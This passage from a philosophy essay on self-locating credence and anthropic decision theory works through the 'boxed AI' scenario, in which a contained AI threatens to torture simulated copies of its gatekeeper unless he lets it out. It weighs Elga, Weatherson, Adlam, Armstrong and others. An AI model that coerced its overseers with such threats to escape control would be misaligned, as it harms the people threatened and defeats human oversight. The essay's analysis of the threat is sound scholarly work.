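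Weatherson also tests the principle on stranger cases. He thinks Elga could answer the first, in which Dr Evil has made 999 duplicates of a student called Dakota and put the thousand Dakotas in coloured cells numbered from 0 to 999. Cell 0 is green, and the colours change very gradually through blue at 250, red at 500 and yellow at 750, then back to green. Nobody can tell neighbouring cells apart by looking.

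According to the principle, Dakota should give equal credence to being number 0 and number 1, since the two feel the same. The same goes for numbers 1 and 2, and so on round the circle, so she should give equal credence to all thousand. But she can see that her walls are bright green, so she should give no credence to being number 500, whose walls are red.

The problem is that small differences add up, so the first and last cells in a long row can look quite different even though each cell looks the same as the next. But if each possibility in a row deserves the same credence as the next, they all deserve the same credence. Weatherson describes two replies and considers both defensible. One is to deny that neighbouring cells are indistinguishable, as the philosopher Delia Graff Fara has done for colours. The other is to count two situations as similar only if they are indistinguishable from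 all the same situations. Suppose people can tell two cells apart only if they are at least ten places apart. Cell 10 then looks different from cell 0 but not from cell 1, so cells 0 and 1 are not similar in the stricter sense.

On either reply, near matches don't count, so the principle might not apply to copies that an AI made carelessly, with differences too slight for Dave to notice. This should give Dave little reassurance, because it would be strange if a tiny change in the colour of a copy's walls entitled him to be sure that he was the original.

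Morgan's case is harder for Elga. Dr Evil, who can make duplicates faster and faster, has accidentally made infinitely many of her. He has written a serial number on each woman's leg in invisible ink, with 0 for the original. By the principle, Morgan must give every number the same credence. If that credence were above 0, however small, the credences for enough numbers would add up to more than 1. She must therefore give each number a credence of 0, although she is certain that she has one of them.

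This breaks countable additivity, the rule that when possibilities exclude one another and can be listed one after another, even without end, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Morgan's credences for the individual numbers add up to 0, but her credence that she has some number is 1. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought the rule was wrong because it prevents anyone from regarding all the whole numbers as equally likely. Weatherson calls this a decent argument, so he makes Morgan's position worse.

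Dr Evil has also made Morgan immortal. Every fifty years he wipes her memories and returns her to the state she was in when he duplicated her. He then writes the number of wipes so far on her right leg, again invisibly. Morgan wonders whether the number on her left leg is at least as large as the number on her right.

- Suppose the left number is 57. Then the answer is yes for 58 possible right numbers, from 0 to 57, and no for infinitely many. By the principle, her credence in yes should be 0. The same reasoning works for any left number.
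- Suppose instead that the right number is 68. Then the answer is no for 68 possible left numbers and yes for infinitely many. Her credence in yes should now be 1, and again the same reasoning works for any right number.

If you would have a certain credence in a claim whatever you learned about some further question, you should normally have that credence already. Morgan can't follow this rule for both legs, because one would require a credence of 0 and the other a credence of 1. Anyone who accepts Elga's principle must therefore give up the rule. Weatherson finds the rule more plausible than the principle, so he considers the case good but not conclusive evidence against the principle.

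He considers strengthening the argument with bets. A trickster could sell Morgan a bet on the answer, tell her one of the numbers and buy the bet back for half the price. But he also gives two objections. The mistake that loses Morgan money need not be in her credences, and clever enough tricksters can take money from almost any immortal.

Morgan can avoid the conflict by using ranges instead of single credences. If she learnt that her left number was small, her range for yes would stay close to 0, and the larger the number, the higher her range would reach. No single credence is right for every possible left number, so she can't draw a conclusion before she learns the number.

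Dave might reply that a computer can hold only finitely many copies of him. Weatherson anticipates this reply with a case about Odysseus. Dr Evil rolls a fair die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on 6. If it doesn't, he releases Odysseus for now, makes two duplicates of him as he was when he came in, and tells them the same story. He then rolls again. If the die lands on 6, he tortures both duplicates, and if not, he makes two duplicates of each, and so on until a 6 comes up. If a 6 never comes up, he will torture everyone, but this has probability zero.

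The die gives Odysseus a 1/6 chance of torture. But he can also estimate his risk from the share of people who are tortured. If the game ends on the first roll, Dr Evil tortures the only Odysseus there is. If it ends on the second, he tortures two out of three, and on the third, four out of seven. However long the game lasts, he tortures more than half, so by the principle Odysseus should put his risk above 1/2. Weatherson concludes that the principle causes trouble even if infinitely many duplicates are merely possible.

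However, this problem depends on the number of possible duplicates being unlimited. If Dave knows that there are exactly N copies, his credences of 1/(N+1) add up to 1 and he faces neither Morgan's conflict nor Odysseus's. A defender of the principle could restrict it to cases like Dave's. The defender would then have to explain why symmetry justifies even odds among a million people but not among infinitely many, and could answer that even odds violate countable additivity only in the infinite case.

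### What to do with a range

Dr Evil has only ten minutes to decide, and a range of credences may not settle what he should do. Suppose that he would lose 20 units of whatever he values if he were tortured, and that by surrendering he would lose 10 if he really is Dr Evil and nothing if he is Dup.

| Credence in being Dup | Expected loss if he refuses | Expected loss if he surrenders |
|---|---|---|
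| 0.2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 2 |

With a credence of 0.2 he should refuse, and with 0.5 or 0.8 he should surrender. If his credence is the whole range, he needs a further rule to decide. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast three such rules in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. All three agree with ordinary expected utility when the set of probability functions has only one member.

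Γ-maximin, the most cautious of the three, selects the option with the best worst case. The worst expected loss is 16 if Dr Evil refuses and 8 if he surrenders, so he should surrender. Maximality excludes an option only if some other option does better on every function in the set. Neither of Dr Evil's options beats the other on every function, so he may choose either. E-admissibility permits any option that is best on at least one function, so it also permits both. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares these with several other rules and uses a numerical example to show how they differ.

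Weatherson's objection therefore doesn't imply that Dr Evil should refuse. On the cautious rule, a range of 0.2 to 0.8 leads to the same decision as even odds, because he compares 80% of the harm of torture with 80% of the harm of surrender. The more permissive rules allow him to refuse, but only if his range goes low enough. If T is the harm of the torture and L is the harm done if the original gives in, refusing has the smaller expected loss only when his credence that he is a copy is below L/(T+L). If torture would be a thousand times worse than giving in, the bottom of his range has to be below about 0.001. With a range of 0.2 to 0.8, he should then surrender under any of the three rules.

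In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) also argues against ranges in general. He holds that perfectly rational people always have precise credences, because imprecise ones can lead them to handle a series of bets badly. For example, one bet might pay Dr Evil 3 coins if he is the original and cost him 2 if he is the duplicate, while a second bet reverses the payments. Together they guarantee him 1 coin. But with a range of 0.2 to 0.8, maximality allows him to turn down the first and then the second, and so miss that coin.

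Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires, and that someone with imprecise credences can still make a sensible series of choices. In any case, Dr Evil faces a single choice, and his credences may leave both options open. Weatherson accepts this, saying that ignorance about who you are offers "little or no guidance" when you have to decide. He also quotes Keynes's observation that practical people have to act anyway, and behave as if they had calculated the odds.

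### Whether the original has different evidence

Weatherson's ranges treat the original and the copy alike, but externalists about evidence have a reason to treat them differently. They hold that a person's evidence depends partly on his surroundings, so two people can feel exactly the same and have different evidence. The philosopher Timothy Williamson connects a person's evidence with what he knows. If Dave knows that he has hands, then on this view that fact is part of his evidence and rules out his being a simulation, even though a simulated Dave would feel just as sure.

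An externalist could even accept a version of the indifference principle. As Builes describes it, the principle requires you to be indifferent between hypotheses about who you are that are compatible with your evidence. If Dave's evidence includes the sight of a real terminal, only one hypothesis is compatible with it, so the principle doesn't require him to give any other hypothesis equal weight.

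The philosopher John Campbell extends the idea from evidence to experience. He holds that two prisoners looking at duplicate coffee cups in duplicate cells have different experiences, because each experiences his own cup. If he is right, Elga's principle may be true but has hardly any use, since the people in Elga's examples never have matching experiences.

Weatherson's *Are You a Sim?* (2003) makes a similar point against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that if most people with experiences like ours are simulated, we should think that we probably are too. Bostrom's argument requires that our evidence have no bearing on whether we are simulated. Weatherson replies that seeing a dagger may provide different evidence from having a simulated experience of one. He adds that people who aren't externalists can say this too. The philosopher W. V. Quine took evidence to be the stimulation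 of our sense organs, and a simulated person has no eyes to stimulate. Quine's view would distinguish Dave's evidence from that of his copies, but not Dr Evil's from Dup's, because Dup has ordinary eyes and looks at a replica battlestation.

Another argument in the same paper is weaker against the boxed-AI threat. Weatherson imagines a rational woman who knows that more than 90% of human-like people are simulated. She has had an experience, such as stubbing her toe in a certain way while watching baseball, that she is almost sure nobody else has had. He defines a "suman" as a human who has had this experience or a simulated person who hasn't. Nearly all simulated people are sumans, so more than 85% of human-like people are sumans.

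If her credences had to match these proportions, she would be over 90% sure that she was simulated and over 85% sure that she was a suman, so she would have to be more than 75% sure that she was both. But no simulated suman has had the experience, and she knows that she has had it. Weatherson concludes that Bostrom needs some reason for applying his rule to "simulated" and not to "suman". Elga's principle avoids the problem because it covers only people whose experiences match, such as the copies of Dave, who all seem to remember stubbing the same toe.

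Weatherson concludes that someone who stays confident that she is human has broken no rule of reasoning, even if she knows that most people like her are simulated. Bostrom (2005), in *The simulation argument*, answers him on both externalism and the invented predicate. A later email exchange, which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2011) published on his blog, sets out one of Bostrom's arguments about externalism. If you knew that everyone with your experiences was simulated, you could deduce that you were. So as the proportion rose from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, your credence that you were simulated should also approach 1. It would be odd for it to stay at 0 while a single unsimulated person was left and then jump to 1.

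Schwitzgebel replies that the one unsimulated person might have better grounds for his belief than all the others. Napoleon has his own grounds for thinking he is Napoleon, and arguably he shouldn't lose confidence however many deluded people think they are Napoleon too. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that the two cases differ in important ways. One obvious difference is that a deluded man's life is not much like Napoleon's, since no army obeys his orders, whereas a copy of Dave would find nothing missing from his experience, however long he searched.

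Bostrom answers with the example of a person who moves in and out of a simulation on alternate days without noticing. Every day he is confident that he is outside, so he accepts a bet that wins him £1 if he is right and loses him £9 if he is wrong. After a hundred days he will have won £50 and lost £450. A reader of the blog defended the externalist by pointing out that the externalist advises Napoleon to bet that he is Napoleon, but advises people who are deluded into thinking they are Napoleon not to. If everyone followed this advice, most of them would keep their money.

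But the man who changes places every day can't follow it, because he would have to bet only on the days he is outside, and he can't tell which days those are. He also can't say that somebody else is making the losing bets. Dave has the same problem. An externalist may tell him that if he is the original, his evidence shows that he is, but every copy would also think it had that evidence. Weatherson himself notes that people don't always know what their evidence is.

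Externalists can fairly reply that this is true of ordinary perception too. A man who sees his hands knows he has them, even though he might not notice if he were hallucinating. But he has no particular reason to think he is hallucinating, whereas Dave knows that a million people in his world are having this same experience and that all but one of them are in a computer. Someone holding a genuine banknote might know it was genuine until he learnt that 99 of every 100 notes in circulation were perfect forgeries. It is at least plausible that he would then stop knowing it, and that Dave likewise stops knowing he is looking at a real terminal once he learns about the copies. If so, Dave loses the evidence that was supposed to distinguish him from them.

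Weatherson doesn't consider externalism a devastating objection to Elga, who presumably rejects it. He thinks it mainly reduces the number of philosophers who will find the principle useful. He gives more weight to the possibility that Al doesn't know whether externalism is true. If Al doesn't know, he can't tell whether waking up gives him a reason to change his credence in heads, or in which direction. Weatherson takes this as another reason for Al to have a range of credences.

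## The case that no lottery decided who you are

When the AI asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box, no random draw has assigned him to a body. One man went on sitting in his chair while the AI started N programs. It is natural to picture a lottery that put Dave in one of N+1 bodies, and if one had taken place, he would almost certainly be a copy, because only one of the bodies is the original.

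Elga never says that there was a draw, and his indifference principle doesn't mention one. Some critics reply that without a draw, odds of N to 1 are not the odds of anything. Weatherson thinks that Dave doesn't know how likely he is to be a copy, but these critics go further and doubt that there is any such likelihood to know.

### Two ways of not knowing where you are

Adlam gives the most careful version of the objection in *Against Self-Location*, which the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* lists in its 2027 volume. She first separates two kinds of uncertainty. When she sets no alarm, she wakes without knowing whether it is, say, seven or eight. In any one possible world she wakes only once that morning, so the two times belong to different worlds. Her body determined when she woke, and her credences should reflect what she knows about how it works. Adlam calls this uncertainty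 superficially self-locating, because someone else, such as a doctor wondering how long she slept, could share it and arrive at the same credences.

Self-locating uncertainty is pure when all the positions a person might occupy belong to the same world. Suppose researchers make two copies of a sleeping woman, destroy her original body, and dye the left copy's hair blue and the right copy's green. Both copies know this, but each wakes and, before seeing her hair, wonders what colour it is. An onlooker can't share this uncertainty, because for him the question would be whether the woman with blue hair has blue hair.

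Dave's uncertainty is pure in the same way if the copies match him exactly. An engineer who examines the machine has no need to assign a probability to the man outside the box being outside it, since that is true by definition.

A small change to the case turns uncertainty about which copy you are into uncertainty about what the world is like. Suppose one of the dyes stings, and the copies don't know which. The copy who wakes with sore eyes can ask whether the woman with sore eyes has blue hair, and an onlooker can now ask the same question. The blue dye stings in some possible worlds and the green dye in others, so ordinary evidence about hair dye is relevant to the answer.

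In superficial cases, some process settles where or when a person is, and her credences should follow what she knows about that process. In pure cases, Adlam finds no such process for credences to follow. Dr Evil was on the moon all along and the PDF built Dup in a laboratory, but no further event made someone one of them rather than the other. Adlam thinks equal odds seem obvious because nearly all the self-locating uncertainty in daily life is superficial, and we apply habits that work there to pure cases.

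Adlam can also use this distinction to answer Elga's proof. In Coma, only one man wakes, and the two possibilities belong to different worlds. The uncertainty is therefore superficial, and Adlam can agree that the credence in heads should be 10%, the coin's chance of heads. Elga's third premise is that when both men wake, Al should have the same 10% credence in heads if he supposes that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails. Adlam rejects this premise because that credence depends on how Al divides his belief between the two men, which on her view is up to him, so it can't have a fixed value.

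This view requires abandoning the usual rule for learning from evidence. People normally expect that if they learn a supposition is true, they will adopt the credence they already had on that supposition. The man who is 90% confident that he is Al therefore has a credence of 50% in heads on Elga's supposition. In Delayed Coma, whoever is still awake after five minutes learns that the supposition is true. If the coin's chance settles the matter, the man should now have a credence of 10% in heads, rather than the 50% the usual rule requires. He no longer has to believe that an unseen coin has become five times likelier to have landed heads. Adlam accepts that there is no uniquely rational way to revise pure self-locating credences, and she leaves most of that subject for later work.

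### Whose winnings count

Defenders of equal odds often appeal to betting. Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) describes a dungeon of a hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. If every prisoner bets that his cell is blue, ninety of them win. Bostrom adds that any credence other than 90% would let an outsider offer the prisoners bets on which they are sure to lose money as a group.

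The same calculation works for Dave and his N copies. Suppose each can buy a ticket that pays £1 if he is a copy. If all N+1 of them buy one, N win and one loses. Together they collect £N, so they break even when the price is N/(N+1) of a pound. With nine copies, that is 90p. At 95p, the ten of them would pay £9.50 and collect £9. If they all declined at 50p, they would miss a combined profit of £4.

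Adlam replies that this only shows how to make the group rich. A gambler usually wants to win money for himself, and Dave may not care what nine other people win. Of course, he can't find a way of betting that favours him over his duplicates, since they all think alike and will all make the same bet. But he can still choose whose winnings to aim at, and Adlam shows that this choice fixes the credences he should bet with. If *c* is the weight he puts on one person's winnings, the best bets are those of someone whose credence in being that person is

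*c* / (the sum of the weights for everyone he might be).

Equal weights give equal credences. In a shorter essay on the same argument, Adlam imagines seven duplicates, each with hair a different colour of the rainbow, and supposes that the red-haired one will die soon after the experiment. All seven might reasonably bet in a way that benefits only the other six, since the red-haired one would have no time to spend her money. They would then bet as if each had no chance of having red hair.

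The philosopher David Albert gives a stranger example. Researchers randomly assign the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 to five copies of a person, then feed them in proportion to those numbers during a year-long coma. When the copies wake, each bets on what her number is. If they all bet on 1, two win. But if they think a larger person's winnings matter more, and their masses have ended up in proportion to their food, they should all bet on 10. Only one then wins, but she has 10/18 of the total mass.

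In an ordinary bet, a gambler who wants to win as much money as possible on a die must still find out whether it is loaded. In a pure case, nothing is left to find out once the weights are chosen. Adlam therefore treats the credences as a measure of how much a person cares about each of his duplicates, or a "caring measure", a term she takes from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Rationality doesn't determine what people should care about, but it does rule out negative weights, which would lead the duplicates to accept bets that lose money for every one of them.

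This is a good answer to Bostrom's argument about money, but it fits the boxed-AI threat less well. The red-haired duplicate doesn't count because she won't live to enjoy her winnings. Adlam says the same of Boltzmann brains, most of which last only a moment. But Dave's copies will last for a thousand subjective years, and they are the only people the AI can torture. Dave could still give them no weight, as he did when he said he doesn't care about simulations. Adlam's account allows this even though he may be a simulation himself, but every copy will give the same answer and so give no weight to his own torture.

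Dave may also have a selfish wish to avoid torture, whichever of the N+1 people he is. The weights can't express this wish, because it isn't a preference for any particular body and so doesn't give him a value of *c* for each one.

### How to divide the possibilities

Perhaps reason requires equal credence even when nobody is betting. Adlam compares this idea with an older principle of indifference, which tells people to give equal credence to possibilities that their evidence doesn't distinguish. But the results depend on how they divide up the possibilities. In a simple form of Bertrand's paradox, someone who divides the roll of a die into "one" and "not one" will give "one" a probability of 1/2.

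Adlam's main example is a needle dropped on a wooden floor whose boards are as wide as the needle is long. If you treat all the needle's angles as equally likely, the probability that it crosses a crack is 2/π, or about 0.64. If you treat every distance it could span across the boards as equally likely, the probability is 0.5. To choose between these assumptions, you need to know how people drop the needle. All angles are equally likely if they drop it blindly, but not if they aim at the cracks. Adlam concludes that the older principle is a useful first guess about a process, which experiments can show to be wrong.

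Dave can also divide his possibilities in more than one way. His credence that he is a copy is N/(N+1) if he counts people, but 1/2 if he counts only the categories "original" and "copy", however many copies there are. Builes answers that his version of the principle specifies the division, because it applies to complete descriptions of a position in the world. Adlam replies that a "Die Principle" that always gives each face of a die the same probability would be perfectly clear but wrong about loaded dice. People discover that a die is loaded by studying how it falls, but Dave has nothing similar to study because no process put him where he is.

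Adlam and Builes agree that nothing could favour one duplicate over another. Builes thinks this makes 1/2 the only credence that isn't arbitrary. Adlam points out that with a fair die there are reasons and they balance, while with duplicates there can't be any reasons at all, so she thinks nothing constrains the credence. Builes also objects that two duplicates with uneven credences would disagree about who is safe. Adlam replies that this disagreement reveals a mistake only if there is one right answer. Her reply is fair, but it won't persuade anyone who already thinks there is one.

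She is less convincing when she objects that counting conscious people at all gives consciousness a special role in physics. A rule about how believers should divide their beliefs can hardly avoid counting believers, and it makes no claim about physics. Her better evidence is that some physicists who accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics weight observers by a physical quantity instead of counting them equally. If they are right, counting people is not always correct. But nobody has suggested a similar quantity that would favour the man in the chair over the copies in the computer.

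### Whether "I" is a random sample

The forum writer dadadarren reaches a similar conclusion more directly in *The Validity of Self-Locating Probabilities*. Suppose a scientist clones you tonight, and the clone has all your memories. In the morning you ask how likely it is that you are the original. dadadarren accepts that if somebody picked one of the two people at random, the chance of picking the original would be 1/2. But you didn't identify yourself by picking someone at random. An identical twin knows which of the two people in the room he is without looking for a birthmark. On this view, "I" is a starting point with no further explanation, so treating yourself as a random sample of the two adds an assumption. Without that assumption, dadadarren thinks the only reasonable answer is "I don't know".

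One reader replied that the scientist knows the answer, so you can ask how likely he is to say "original". dadadarren accepts that the scientist would give a definite answer but denies that this creates a probability. The two seem to mean different things by "probability". The reader uses it to describe his own ignorance, which requires no sampling, while dadadarren asks what would happen if you repeated the experiment many times.

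Suppose the scientist repeats the cloning. After each round, everyone goes back to bed and he clones each of them. After *n* rounds there are 2ⁿ people, each with a different sequence of being the original or the clone. After ten rounds there are 1,024 people. One has been the original every time, one has been the clone every time, and 252 have been the original exactly five times.

| Rounds | People | Share who were the original in 40–60% of rounds |
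|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 66% |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 96% |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | over 99.99% |

If the scientist told people after each round whether they were the original or the clone, nearly everyone would end up with a record resembling a series of fair coin flips. A reader who made a similar argument added that even someone who had been the original every time should expect a 50% chance of being the original in the next round, since he knows how the procedure works. If the scientist made N clones of each person instead of one, nearly everyone would eventually have been a clone in about N/(N+1) of the rounds.

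dadadarren answers that this argument looks at all the people from the outside. It shows that somebody picked at random would probably have a balanced record. To conclude that your own record will probably be balanced, you have to assume that you are like somebody picked at random, which is the assumption in dispute. If you follow only yourself from one round to the next, nothing makes the share of rounds in which you are the original settle at any particular figure.

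Bostrom also appeals to repeated bets, and Adlam answers him differently. To add up one person's winnings, someone has to follow her through the rounds, and could then pick her out by her earlier results. But the two people who wake after a given round have the same earlier results, so neither can use them to work out which one she is. Each of them sees one outcome of that round, and a single outcome can't show that 1/2 was the right credence.

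The critics are right that repetition doesn't prove the odds are even. A hundred coin tosses can also come out in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, most of them roughly balanced, but we expect a balanced result only because we think every sequence is equally likely. With a coin, the physics of the toss supports that belief. The critics' position is still uncomfortable, because after a thousand rounds nearly everyone would have been the original about 500 times, and dadadarren would have to tell them they still had no reason to expect an even chance next time.

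The case changes if the scientist tosses a coin after each round to decide which of the two people to kill. Only one person is then left each time, and ordinary chance makes it very likely that the survivor's record is balanced. The coin toss adds the random selection that was missing before. Dave goes through no such selection, because the AI can't kill the man outside the box or put him in the place of a copy.

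### Two cities and two days

In *No, You Don't Need Self-Locating Evidence*, Ape in the coat objects to self-locating probabilities on different grounds, and his view would not help Dave. He is answering *You Need Self-Locating Evidence!* by Bentham's Bulldog, another blogger. Bentham's Bulldog imagines one clone of himself in a dark bunker in California and another in Paris. Each knows about both clones and wonders which one he is, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks each should assign a 50% probability to being in California.

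Ape in the coat agrees about the 50% but thinks that ordinary probability theory already provides it. He says that if the experiment were run many times, he would be in Paris in half of the trials and in California in the other half, and that the other clone makes no difference. With one original and N copies, the same method seems to give an N/(N+1) chance of being a copy. But every trial has one clone in Paris and one in California, so saying that "I" am in Paris in half of them assumes the random draw that dadadarren rejects. One of his readers makes the related point that the answer depends entirely on a theory of personal identity.

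Ape in the coat does reject probabilities in cases of memory loss, such as the Sleeping Beauty problem, where Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday in the same trial if the coin lands tails. He says that "today is Monday" is then neither simply true nor simply false of the trial, so it has no probability. It is hard to see why two days in one trial should be different from two cities. If "I" can pick out one of two clones, "today" should pick out one of two days. Another reader objects that a bookmaker could offer Beauty, while she is awake, a bet that it is Monday, and that she would either win or lose it.

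Bentham's Bulldog, in *Debate With Ape In The Coat About Anthrpics*, presses the point with another case, although Ape in the coat says that his opponent has misrepresented him on some points. In this case, you wake every day for four years with no memory of the days before. Someone gives you a cake on every ordinary day and stabs you in the eye on the leap day. Surely you can wake up and think that you probably won't be stabbed today. This is a problem for Adlam too, because she applies her argument to different times in one person's life. On her view, someone who wakes every morning convinced that he will be stabbed that day has broken no rule, although he will be wrong on 1,460 mornings out of 1,461.

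Another example in the exchange comes from a paper by Vincent Conitzer. You wake on two days, see a fair coin land each day, and on the second day have forgotten the first. Today's coin lands heads. Bentham's Bulldog thinks your credence that the two coins land differently should still be 1/2. But if you can't have credences about which day it is, all you have learnt is that at least one coin landed heads. That leaves three equally likely pairs of results, and the coins differ in two of them, so your credence that they differ rises to 2/3. It would also have risen to 2/3 if you had seen tails, so you could have predicted the rise before you woke.

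Ape in the coat accepts the 2/3 and defends it with simulated bets. If you may bet once per experiment, provided at least one coin lands heads, the fair odds put the chance of two heads at 1/3. If you may bet every time you wake and see heads, they put it at 1/2. He says the odds differ because, with the second kind of bet, you collect twice when both coins land heads. Adlam would expect this result, since the odds depend on whose winnings you add up.

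### How far this helps Dave

Adlam thinks the simulation argument shows only that if you care equally about everyone whose experiences match yours, you should believe you are probably simulated. The same condition applies to the AI's question to Dave. If she is right, he makes no mistake by refusing to accept a probability of N/(N+1) that he is simulated.

But neither her answer nor dadadarren's is much comfort to a man who is afraid of a thousand years of torture. She gives him no reason to think he is the original, and every copy is just as free to be confident that he himself is. dadadarren offers him less, because someone who has to answer "I don't know" can't be confident either way.

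Adlam considers an objection that resembles Bostrom's reply to the externalists. If I know that nobody with my experiences is simulated, I can be certain that I'm not, so if one in a thousand of them is, surely I should still be nearly certain. She answers that my certainty in the first case comes from the fact that experiences like mine can't occur in a simulation. If even one simulated person has my experiences, that claim is false and I lose my whole reason for certainty, so certainty need not fade gradually into near-certainty. Many people will still find it hard to believe that someone makes no mistake in being sure that he is the one simulated person in a thousand.

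The AI could also easily take away Dave's freedom. Suppose there are nine copies, and Dave knows that the AI has randomly assigned the numbers 1 to 10 among the ten people and is showing each person his own number. Dave sees a 7. Exactly one person sees a 7 however the numbers are assigned, so Dave is now in the position of the woman with sore eyes. An onlooker can ask whether the person who saw the 7 is the original, and a real draw gave that a one in ten chance. By Adlam's own standard this uncertainty is superficial, so it seems that Dave should now be 90% confident that he is a copy. Any other number would have had the same effect, and he could have worked that out before he looked. It is strange that he may be confident of being the original until he sees a number he knows to be meaningless.

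He could defend his confidence by pointing out that the original was as likely as any copy to get the 7, but he would then have to believe that the AI probably dealt the 7 to the original, even though he knows the chance of this was one in ten. Dogramaci and colleagues find similar puzzles about chance in views that favour some positions over others. dadadarren could still answer "I don't know", but would have to accept that the man who saw the 7 is 90% likely to be a copy, and that he is that man.

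## The case for refusing whatever the odds

Dave has to answer the AI whatever he concludes about being a copy. Some people who accept that he is almost certainly a copy think he should refuse anyway, because an AI that could foresee his refusal would have had no reason to threaten him. That argument has to outweigh a simple calculation in favour of giving in.

### What refusing costs

Suppose Dave cares only about himself and has a credence of N/(N+1) that he is a copy. As before, T is the harm of torturing one copy, and L is the harm done if the original gives in. If Dave refuses, he suffers T if he is a copy and nothing if he is the original, so his expected loss is N/(N+1) × T. If he gives in, he loses L if he is the original and nothing if he is a copy, so his expected loss is 1/(N+1) × L. Both losses have the same denominator, so he should give in when N × T is larger than L.

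For example, suppose there are a million copies, and the AI's escape would be 100,000 times as bad for Dave as the torture. His expected loss is almost 1 × T if he refuses and about 0.1 × T if he gives in, so he should give in. With only a thousand copies, he should refuse. Very large numbers of copies can still help the AI because L counts only if Dave is the original, and the chance of that falls from about one in a thousand to one in a million, while his credence that he is a copy barely changes.

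Now suppose Dave cares equally about everyone involved. He and the copies are in the same state of mind, so he expects them all to answer alike and can think of himself as choosing one policy for all N+1 of them. If they all refuse, the AI tortures N copies, for a total harm of N × T. If they all give in, the original lets the AI out, for a harm of L. He too should give in when N × T is larger than L, but he doesn't need to know how likely he is to be a copy. His decision would be the same even if Weatherson and Adlam are both right that the evidence doesn't fix that credence.

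If Dave cares only about the original, the torture of the copies doesn't count, and he should refuse however many there are.

| What Dave cares about | Harm he counts if all refuse | Harm he counts if all give in | He gives in when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Himself, with credence N/(N+1) of being a copy | N × T/(N+1) | L/(N+1) | N × T > L |
| Everyone equally | N × T | L | N × T > L |
| Only the original | 0 | L | Never |

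A selfish Dave and a Dave who cares about everyone make the same comparison, but probably with different numbers. The selfish Dave counts only his own losses, and he might well prefer death to a thousand years of torture. The Dave who cares about everyone has to count all the people the AI might kill. Three million copies tortured for a thousand years each would suffer for three billion years in total. If the AI killed eight billion people who would each have lived another forty years, they would lose 320 billion years of life. On those figures, this Dave should give in only if a year of torture is more than about a hundred times as bad as losing a year of life, and that leaves out future generations.

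One commenter on Armstrong's post objected to adding up the copies' suffering like this. The commenter argued that the copies share Dave's values, so if he would accept torture to keep a dangerous AI in its box, each of them would too, and their consent should count. It probably should count for something, but Dave might be willing to suffer alone to save the world and still think that a million people suffering for it is too many.

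### Choosing without a credence

Armstrong later built a general theory on the idea that people can decide what to do in such cases without working out how likely they are to be each of the people they might be. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) applies the theory to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and she must decide how much to pay for it.

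The answer depends on what she cares about. Suppose she wants to raise money for a cause. She can't tell her wakings apart, so she will make the same choice each time. If the price is *x*, she loses *x* after heads and gains 2(1 − *x*) after tails. Her expected gain is

½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2,

so she should buy at any price below about 67p. But if she treats her two waking selves as separate people and cares about their average welfare, she should count the gain after tails as 1 − *x*. Her expected gain is then ½ − *x*, and she should pay no more than 50p.

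These prices match the credences that two rival rules give to tails. Under the self-indication assumption, a possible world gains credence in proportion to the number of observers in it who could be you, so tails gets 2/3. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all observers in some reference class, which here leaves tails at 1/2. Armstrong gets both prices from the same even chance of heads and tails by changing only what Beauty values.

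Selfishness is harder to define than altruism. Armstrong imagines two women, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who are identical apart from their names. Both exist after tails, but only one exists after heads. If Beauty identifies with her own body, she ignores the half of the possible losses after heads that occur when only Snow White exists, and she will pay up to 67p. If she counts whichever woman exists after heads as herself, all those losses matter to her and she will pay only up to 50p.

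Identical people can also want different things. Two nationalists may both put "my country" first and still be on opposite sides of a war. Likewise, if Dave and every copy think "spare me", each wants the AI to spare a different person, whereas they all want the same thing if they think "protect the original".

The theory also needs to explain why Beauty may rely on her other waking self to choose as she does, when neither can influence the other. Under causal decision theory, people should choose the act that will cause the best results, so Beauty would ignore her other self's choice. Under evidential decision theory, they should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, so she would take that choice into account. Armstrong relies instead on what he calls a self-confirming linking, a belief about how people's decisions are related that comes true if they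 all hold it.

He illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If two identical players believe they will choose alike, both will cooperate, and the belief comes true. If they believe they will make opposite choices, both will betray, and the belief turns out false. A follower of anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, then chooses whatever does best given that linking, using only ordinary probabilities such as the coin's. Armstrong doesn't claim this is the ideal decision theory, only that people who follow it can make certain gains.

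Dave and his copies can adopt the belief that they will all answer alike. He then compares N × T with L if he cares equally about everyone, and refuses if he cares only about the original. If the copies are already running, there are N+1 people whatever he answers, so adding up everyone's welfare leads to the same choice as averaging it. The difference would matter if he were unsure whether the copies existed.

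Anthropic decision theory lets Dave avoid the dispute about credences if he cares about the copies or the original, but not if he is afraid only for himself. Beauty makes the same profit at each waking after tails, so she doesn't need to know which one this is. But refusal harms only the copies, and giving in may harm only the original. To weigh these harms, a selfish Dave must decide how much weight to give to being each person, and if he weights them all equally, he is using Elga's indifference principle again.

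### Why the AI might leave a refuser alone

All of these calculations leave out the AI's reasons for making the threat. An AI that can simulate Dave exactly can find out how he will answer before it threatens him. If he will refuse, it has nothing to gain from the threat.

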